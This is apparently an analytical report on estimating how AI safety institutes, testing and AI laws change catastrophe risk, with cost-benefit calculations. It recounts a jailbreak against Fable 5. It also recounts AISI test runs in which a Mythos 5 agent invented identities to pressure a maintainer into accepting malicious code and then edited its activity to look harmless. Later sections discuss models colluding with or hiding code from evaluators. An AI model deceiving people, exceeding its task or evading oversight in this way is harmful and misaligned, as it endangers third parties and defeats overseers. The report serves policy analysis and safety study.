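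According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which reportedly prompted the government's 12 June directive. The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

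Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US centre tested the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

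A reported fault led to a model's withdrawal from the market and to a fix. But neither institute can be credited with finding the fault, and the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal with export controls, a power that no testing body has. The US centre contributed at the end, when its test may have helped convince officials that the model could return. In the worked example, a contribution like this would reduce the losses from delay.

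It's unclear how much risk the fix removed. Anthropic says that the demonstration it saw showed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the fix removed very little risk, while defenders lost access for 18 days. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

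OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, first offered the model only to partners approved by the administration (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). There were about 20 of these partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The preview began on 26 June, and the public release followed on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model to be cleared through a government access process.

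This 13-day delay shows that a government can hold back a release without a licensing law. It isn't evidence that a test found a fault, because a government that holds back every powerful model until it finishes a review will delay sound models too.

Both cases suggest that the second factor, the chance that someone acts, depends heavily on powers that other parts of government hold. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best model for 18 days will probably take an official tester's concerns more seriously. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that after the episode Anthropic promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release, and information on jailbreaks and misuse.

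Public cases are a poor sample for estimating the first two factors. If an institute privately reports a fault and the developer fixes it before release, the public may never learn of it, so the record probably understates what testing achieves. The record can also omit failures. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

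### Indirect effects

An institute can also lower the risk by warning governments about what a model can do, even if it finds no fault in the model. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries then wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). For a country without its own testing institute, such a warning may be the main source of independent information about a foreign model. The warning reduces risk if ministers act on it, for instance by having hospitals and power companies repair old systems sooner.

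Institutes also write standards and build tests. The US centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work and notifying the government.

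The company Scale AI worked with the US centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Keeping the questions private helps make the test reliable, because models can learn the answers to widely published tests. DualChem could inform a risk model of chemical weapons, but a gap between models' answers and experts' judgements doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed.

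Testing standards may eventually matter more through law than through voluntary use. A legislature that wants to require testing needs a method it can cite and people who can check the results, and an institute can supply both. In the SB 1047 example, a national law on frontier models removed 0.2 percentage points of risk over ten years. If an institute's work made such a law one percentage point more likely, expected risk would fall by 0.002 percentage points, or 20 per million, compared with 32 per million from a year of direct testing. Staff who learn to test models in government could later work for the regulator, though the US centre has been losing people and may have fewer to offer.

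### The July 2026 test runs

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks, in 122 total runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

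In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

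Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of scope, compared with one of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are unreliable as rates of misbehaviour because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosted the project, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

AISI had left the internet open, so the agents didn't have to break out of a closed environment, as agents did in some of the developers' incidents that summer. AISI also blames wrongly configured prompts, which led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. It adds that nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet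 access as models became more capable.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then notified GitHub and others affected, began auditing past evaluations, and said it planned an independent review by METR. For future tests, AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that the intended solution works. It will also have to justify internet access for each test.

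AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. That claim has some merit, because developers and other testers now know that a capable model may deceive strangers to finish an assigned task, and AISI published enough detail for them to learn from it. But the evaluation wasn't designed to look for such behaviour, and the agents were active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

An estimate of an institute's effect should therefore subtract the risk that its own tests create. In the worked example, ten tests a year lower the probability of catastrophe by 32 in a million, so testing would do net harm if those tests had a greater chance than that of starting one. This seems very unlikely with the models of 2026 if a catastrophe means an event that kills a tenth of humanity. A test that causes $500 million in damage, the threshold in SB 1047, is easier to imagine because malicious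 code in a widely used project can reach thousands of companies, but testing would also prevent more harm at that threshold. Better containment can reduce the risk without making the tests much less useful.

### False reassurance, goodwill and duplication

A weak test can raise the risk if people trust it too much. AISI found that an agent's apparent capability changes when it is allowed more computing power during an evaluation. A tester with a tight limit could therefore pass a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a well-funded attacker. No standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final answer, such as whether an agent had correctly booked a flight, so they could miss serious mistakes along the way. An agent that completed AISI's challenge by deceiving a stranger would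 have passed that kind of check.

Suppose the test in the worked example finds only 30% of serious faults instead of 80%. It then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 1.2 per million. But if users are less careful because they know the model passed, each missed fault might add 120 per million instead of 100. That adds 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4 per million, so the test slightly raises the risk overall. With the original 80% detection rate, overconfidence adds only 0.4 per million, and the test still lowers the risk by 2.8 per million overall. An institute can limit this harm by publishing how much time and computing power it had and which dangers it didn't test for.

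Both institutes also depend on developers' goodwill. A company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time, so a tester has a reason to soften its findings. The US centre has a similar problem with the White House, because officials have asked its staff to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others expect the closer connection to bring more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Suppose the White House used to receive every finding unaltered and act on 50% of them. If it now acts on 80% of those it receives, but only 60% reach it unaltered, the share that leads to action falls from 50% to 48%.

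Private testers may already do much of the work of national institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role that leaves for government. Suppose three private teams and an institute each have a 40% chance of finding a given fault. If their chances are independent, at least one private team finds it 78% of the time, and adding the institute raises that to 87%. The institute adds nine percentage points, compared with 40 if it were the only tester, and it adds less if all four use the same methods.

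A government team adds most if it can do things that other teams can't, such as using classified knowledge of how states attack networks. It also doesn't need the developer's money, and the developer can't dismiss it like a contractor. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more funding and support.

### Estimates of an institute's effect

None of the forecasting studies described earlier estimated how much a safety institute changes the probability of catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came closest. Its participants estimated how much their forecasts would change based on the results of tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but not whether a government or a developer would act on those results.

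An analyst can still multiply the three factors, but the resulting range is very wide. Suppose the chance of finding a serious missed fault is 1% to 20% per model, the chance that someone acts on it is 10% to 90%, and acting lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 to 300 per million. Testing each model then lowers that probability by 0.01 to 54 per million, before subtracting the risks of testing.

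The institutes could better estimate how many new serious faults they find per model, and how often developers fix them, by recording whether the developer already knew about each serious fault, whether it fixed the fault before release, and whether anyone else found it later. For example, an institute might report 50 serious faults in 20 models, of which developers had missed 20 and fixed 12 of those 20 before release. The institute would then be finding one new serious fault per model, with a 60% chance that the developer fixes it before release. It could publish these totals without naming companies or describing the faults. Estimating how much risk each fix removed would still require a model of how the fault could lead to a catastrophe.

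## Using an estimate in a decision and correcting it later

An estimate as wide as the one for safety institutes can still settle a decision if the policy would be worth its cost even at the low end. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a policy with

benefit = reduction in probability × deaths in the catastrophe × value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together save one life on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

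Suppose a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, including 33 million of the 330 million Americans. If we count only American deaths, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 33 lives in expectation, worth $389 million. At the low end of the range for testing, an institute that tests ten models a year lowers the probability by 0.1 in a million, which is worth $39 million. The American centre costs $10 million a year, so it would pass a cost-benefit test before subtracting the cost of delayed releases and the risk from the tests.

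### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply this test to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion. They start with deliberately cautious assumptions and then use ones they consider more reasonable:

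| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

The cautious case also assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

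Shulman and Thornley assert the 0.1-point reduction without deriving it. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their figures put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so a 0.1-point reduction would remove about 5% of it, which is fairly modest. Their preferred reduction of 0.5 points would remove 27%, which needs much more support than they give. In the cautious case, the smallest reduction that would justify spending $400 billion is 0.1 × 400/646 = 0.062 points.

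The result also provides little evidence about AI laws. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The programme could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar calculation for AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. The share of GDP to spend, *s*, then follows from

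*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so a country should spend about 1.8% of GDP. If effectiveness is 0.001, it should spend about 0.18%. In Jones' full model, optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, but zero in some where the risk is low and spending achieves little. He has no measurement of effectiveness, so he tries values from zero to almost complete effectiveness. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* finds that even the low forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply high spending, if sufficiently cost-effective measures exist.

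People also disagree about whether to count future generations. Shulman and Thornley avoid counting them because they think the best-known argument for doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters would reject. One could reasonably object that someone can care about future people and still limit what a government may demand of present ones, but a finance ministry can't use that view to work out how much risk a billion dollars has to remove. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to pay for the far future. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

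### The smallest effect that justifies a policy

For a law whose effect nobody can estimate well, it helps to calculate the smallest effect that would justify it:

smallest effect = cost / (deaths × value of a statistical life)

At $11.8 million per life, and without discounting, the smallest effects are:

| Cost of the policy | If the catastrophe kills 33 million Americans | If it kills 100,000 Americans |
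|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.026 in a million | 8.5 in a million |
| $1 billion | 2.6 in a million | 0.085 points |
| $100 billion | 0.026 points | 8.5 points |

The pre-release testing law in the earlier example lowered the risk by between 0.0012 and 3.8 points before the offset. If the law costs $1 billion, even the low estimate exceeds the required reduction of 0.00026 points (2.6 in a million). Discounting at 7% over 24 years would make the required reduction about five times larger, and the low estimate would then fall just short. If the law costs $100 billion, the low estimate falls well short but the central one is large enough, so a legislature would need a better estimate before voting.

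The trade group CCIA expects the federal government to save $600 billion by overriding state AI laws. If that were the whole cost of those laws, they would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points to justify it. In the SB 1047 example they lowered it by 0.1 points, which would not be enough. It would be enough if CCIA had overstated the cost by a factor of two. But lost tax revenue is only part of lost output, so the full cost would be higher on CCIA's own assumptions.

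The main downside of many AI laws may be slower progress. Suppose AI will eventually save 100,000 American lives a year through better medicine, and a law delays this by a month. The delay would result in about 8,300 deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the law would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills 33 million Americans by 0.025 percentage points. If AI would save fewer lives through medicine, the required reduction would be proportionally smaller.

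### When the range is wide or includes harm

A range of estimates that spans several orders of magnitude is a problem for the decision only if it includes the smallest effect that would justify the policy. When it does, comparing policies is often easier than estimating the effect of one, because an error in the baseline risk affects all of them. The comparison should cover combinations as well as single policies, since one policy can reduce the benefit of another, as with DNA screening and company safeguards. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research and a monitoring network would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, so the first one adopted removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes only 0.25.

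Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that policies aimed at different threats are also interdependent in this way. When society faces several possible catastrophes, it shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. For example, a country might be willing to give up 40% of its income to prevent any one of three disasters, but it can't give up 120% to prevent all three.

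For a policy that might raise the risk, the test needs the average effect with the harmful cases included. A policy that fails on average may still be worth trying if the government can reverse it. Suppose a law is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.1 points over ten years or to raise it by 0.12. Adopting it for ten years raises the expected risk by 0.01 points. Suppose instead that the law expires after two years unless legislators renew it, a fifth of its effect comes in those two years, and by then they can tell whether it helps. If they renew it only when it does, the expected change is

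0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.024 = −0.038 points

If legislators judge correctly only 80% of the time, the expected reduction is still about 0.02 points. But repealing a law doesn't always undo its effects. If the United States lifted its chip controls, the Chinese factories that the controls had encouraged would remain. A temporary law also gives companies a reason to wait for it to expire instead of complying.

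A government can also fund research before it decides. If the research showed with certainty whether the ten-year law helps, the government would adopt it only in the half of cases where it does, and would gain 0.05 points on average. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.028 points, but one that is right 54% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the law would do more harm than good on average.

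Cheap studies can therefore be valuable when a decision is close and the government will act on the result. At $389 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, a reduction of 0.028 percentage points is worth about $109 billion, far more than it would cost to repeat the laboratory trial with novices or to study how testing rules change developers' conduct.

### Attitudes to risk when one decision matters a great deal

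Two people who agree on every estimate can still prefer different policies if one is more averse to risk. Economists usually expect people to be cautious with their own money. Tomasik (2013), in *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?*, argues that this caution also makes sense for small new charities, which need their first funds to survive, but less so for larger ones. Tomasik also holds that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one. On that view, an altruist should prefer an 11% chance of sparing a hundred animals to the certainty of sparing ten.

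One argument for this attitude, which economists call risk neutrality, is that a single altruist's effect is tiny compared with the total good in the world. Suppose the value of an outcome is the square root of the number of people who survive, so that each additional survivor adds a little less value. With eight billion people alive, saving two strangers is still almost exactly twice as good as saving one, because the curve is nearly straight over such small changes.

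The premise fails when one decision changes the probability of catastrophe by whole percentage points. If a policy lowers the probability by two points, there is a one-in-50 chance that it saves billions of people, which isn't small. On the same square-root scale, a coin toss between eight billion survivors and none is only as good as a guaranteed two billion, while a risk-neutral person would value it at four billion. Strictly, the premise also fails for a donor with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, because the possible effect is just as large. But many people would ignore a chance that small, while hardly anyone would ignore one in 50.

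When everyone's survival is at stake, attitudes to risk can reverse a decision. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of killing everyone a society should accept in return for AI that makes its economy grow by 10% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the answer is 33%. If well-being levels off faster as people get richer, the answer drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halves death rates, even quite a cautious society would accept 25%. If a safety law lowered the risk from 3% to 1%, a society with a 2% limit would build the AI only with the law in place, while a society with a 33% limit would build it either way.

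People can be cautious about how the world turns out or about how much they personally achieve. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that caution about one's own achievement conflicts with pure benevolence. In one of their examples, slightly adapted here, someone chooses before a fair coin toss, and the numbers show how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
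|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 if we do nothing. Option A adds 10 in either case, while option B adds 21 if the world would be worth 0 and nothing if it would be worth 10. Both options then give an even chance of a world worth 10, and otherwise A gives a world worth 20 and B gives one worth 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B, though a person who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A.

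Greaves and colleagues also show how this kind of caution can go wrong for a group. In their example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them succeeds, so together they are certain to save four lives. If each wants to be sure of making a difference himself, both choose the safe project, and together they save the same four lives but also do some harm. Governments could make the same mistake if each funded only measures with a small guaranteed benefit, rather than research that will probably fail but might prevent a catastrophe.

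Greaves and colleagues say only that wanting to make a difference isn't pure benevolence, not that it is wrong. A minister who has to justify spending to voters may have good reasons other than benevolence to prefer a predictable result. Caution about the state of the world, rather than about the difference one makes, might strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, but Greaves and colleagues point out that it can also weaken that case.

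### Checking an estimate before a catastrophe

A policy's effect on the probability of catastrophe may never become observable, but many of the steps behind an estimate will. An analyst can record forecasts for these steps when a law passes, giving one probability for each event if the policy works and another if it doesn't. The table shows some invented examples, with the belief that the policy works starting at 50%:

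| Event by the end of 2027 | Probability if the policy works | Probability if it doesn't | Belief after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: five leading developers let outsiders test every new model before release | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Enforcement: the European Commission fines a developer over safety | 0.35 | 0.3 | 54% |
| Capability gap: Chinese models trail American ones by over nine months | 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% |
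| Incidents: no agent breaks into an outside organisation during a test that year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |

Each row concerns a different policy. For the first, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

Suppose a law would lower the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if it works and by nothing if it doesn't. At a 50% chance of working, its expected reduction is 0.10 points. Suppose also that the probability of the five developers failing to let outsiders test every model by the deadline is 0.4 if the law works and 0.7 if it doesn't. If they miss the deadline, the chance that the law works falls to 36%, and the estimate should fall to 0.07 points. If they meet it, the chance rises to 67%, and the estimate should rise to 0.13 points.

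A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the belief from 67% to 80%. But pieces of evidence about one law are rarely independent. If the five developers that accepted outside testing also publish better safety reports, both changes may come from one decision to take the law seriously, so the reports should raise the belief much less. The analyst should ask how likely the better reports were, given that the developers had already accepted outside testing.

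A fine from the Commission is weak evidence about deterrence, because deterrence can work without one. A wider capability gap is better evidence that chip controls slow Chinese developers, but it isn't evidence that Americans will use the lead for safety. An analyst should use each result to update only the step it tests. Otherwise, evidence that the controls hold back chips could make the analyst almost certain that they reduce the risk of catastrophe.

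Analysts should write down these probabilities before the results arrive, because almost any result can look like support for a law afterwards. If disclosed incidents triple, a supporter can credit the law with better reporting, and an opponent can blame it for failing to prevent the incidents. Analysts should also set the criteria in advance, including who counts as a leading developer and what counts as an outside test.

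### Forecasts as a legal trigger

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving forecasts legal force. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems built on frontier models. The systems would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the probability of particular disasters within one, three, six and 12 months if current plans went ahead. If the probability passed a set threshold, the developer would normally have to pause frontier development. Work could resume after a human audit, once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

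Many existing proposals require action when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Abaluck worries that these tests may measure danger poorly or detect it too late, whereas a forecast could warn regulators in advance. He would first test the evaluators on events that happen more often, such as model releases, benchmark results and security incidents short of a disaster. By his analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. He would therefore include superforecasters' predictions until the models catch up.

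Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In his example, evaluators suppose that OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available through its API before June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then give the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to the model as a substantial contributing cause.

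The forecast needs to estimate the risk if current plans go ahead. Suppose the risk is 10% if development continues and 1% if it pauses, and the law requires a pause whenever the forecast is 5% or more. If evaluators forecast what will actually happen, no forecast can be right, because any forecast of 5% or more causes a pause and makes the risk 1%, while any lower forecast allows development to continue and makes the risk 10%. Forecasting the risk if development continues avoids this problem. But if a high forecast always leads to a pause, nobody can find out whether it was accurate.

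A high risk also doesn't show that a pause would help. If the risk is 10% with continued development and 9.9% with a pause, because developers abroad carry on, the pause lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Abaluck acknowledges that a decision depends most on how different regulations would change the risk. He thinks forecasts of the risk itself can show that some action is needed, though not which one. He proposes immediate action if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10%, and leaves lower thresholds for later work. Most of the risks that forecasters in this field expect would not trigger action under this threshold.

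#### How developers could game the forecasts

A company has a strong reason to influence a forecast that can stop its work. Staff could leave worrying results out of the research notes or schedule a risky release just beyond the 12-month horizon. Abaluck proposes audits, large fines and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. He also wants to keep developers from knowing which models are evaluating them, partly to prevent those models from colluding with the systems they assess. A frontier model might also hide code from the evaluators, and he doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely.

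The rule for combining risks creates another loophole. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. With a 1% threshold, a developer that posed ten independent risks of 0.9% each would stay below it, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 8.6%. Adding the risks would prevent this but could count the same disaster several times, so the agency would need a forecast of the chance that at least one disaster happens.

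Abaluck also wants the evaluators to use prices from prediction markets. If a pause would cost a developer $200 million, the developer could afford to spend $5 million pushing down the price of a catastrophe contract. Traders would have little reason to correct the price, as with other long-term contracts on catastrophe. Developers also control some of the events used to check the evaluators' accuracy, so a company could change a release date at the last minute to make an unwelcome evaluator look unreliable.

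False alarms would cost less if a forecast triggered an inspection instead of a pause. Suppose a pause costs $10 billion, an inspection costs $20 million, and only one of ten alarms is justified. Pausing after all ten alarms would cost $100 billion, while inspecting after each one and pausing only when the danger is real would cost $10.2 billion. Inspecting first works only if inspections reliably detect the danger and developers haven't manipulated the forecast to keep it below the trigger. Inspecting some developers at random would make it harder to avoid scrutiny this way.
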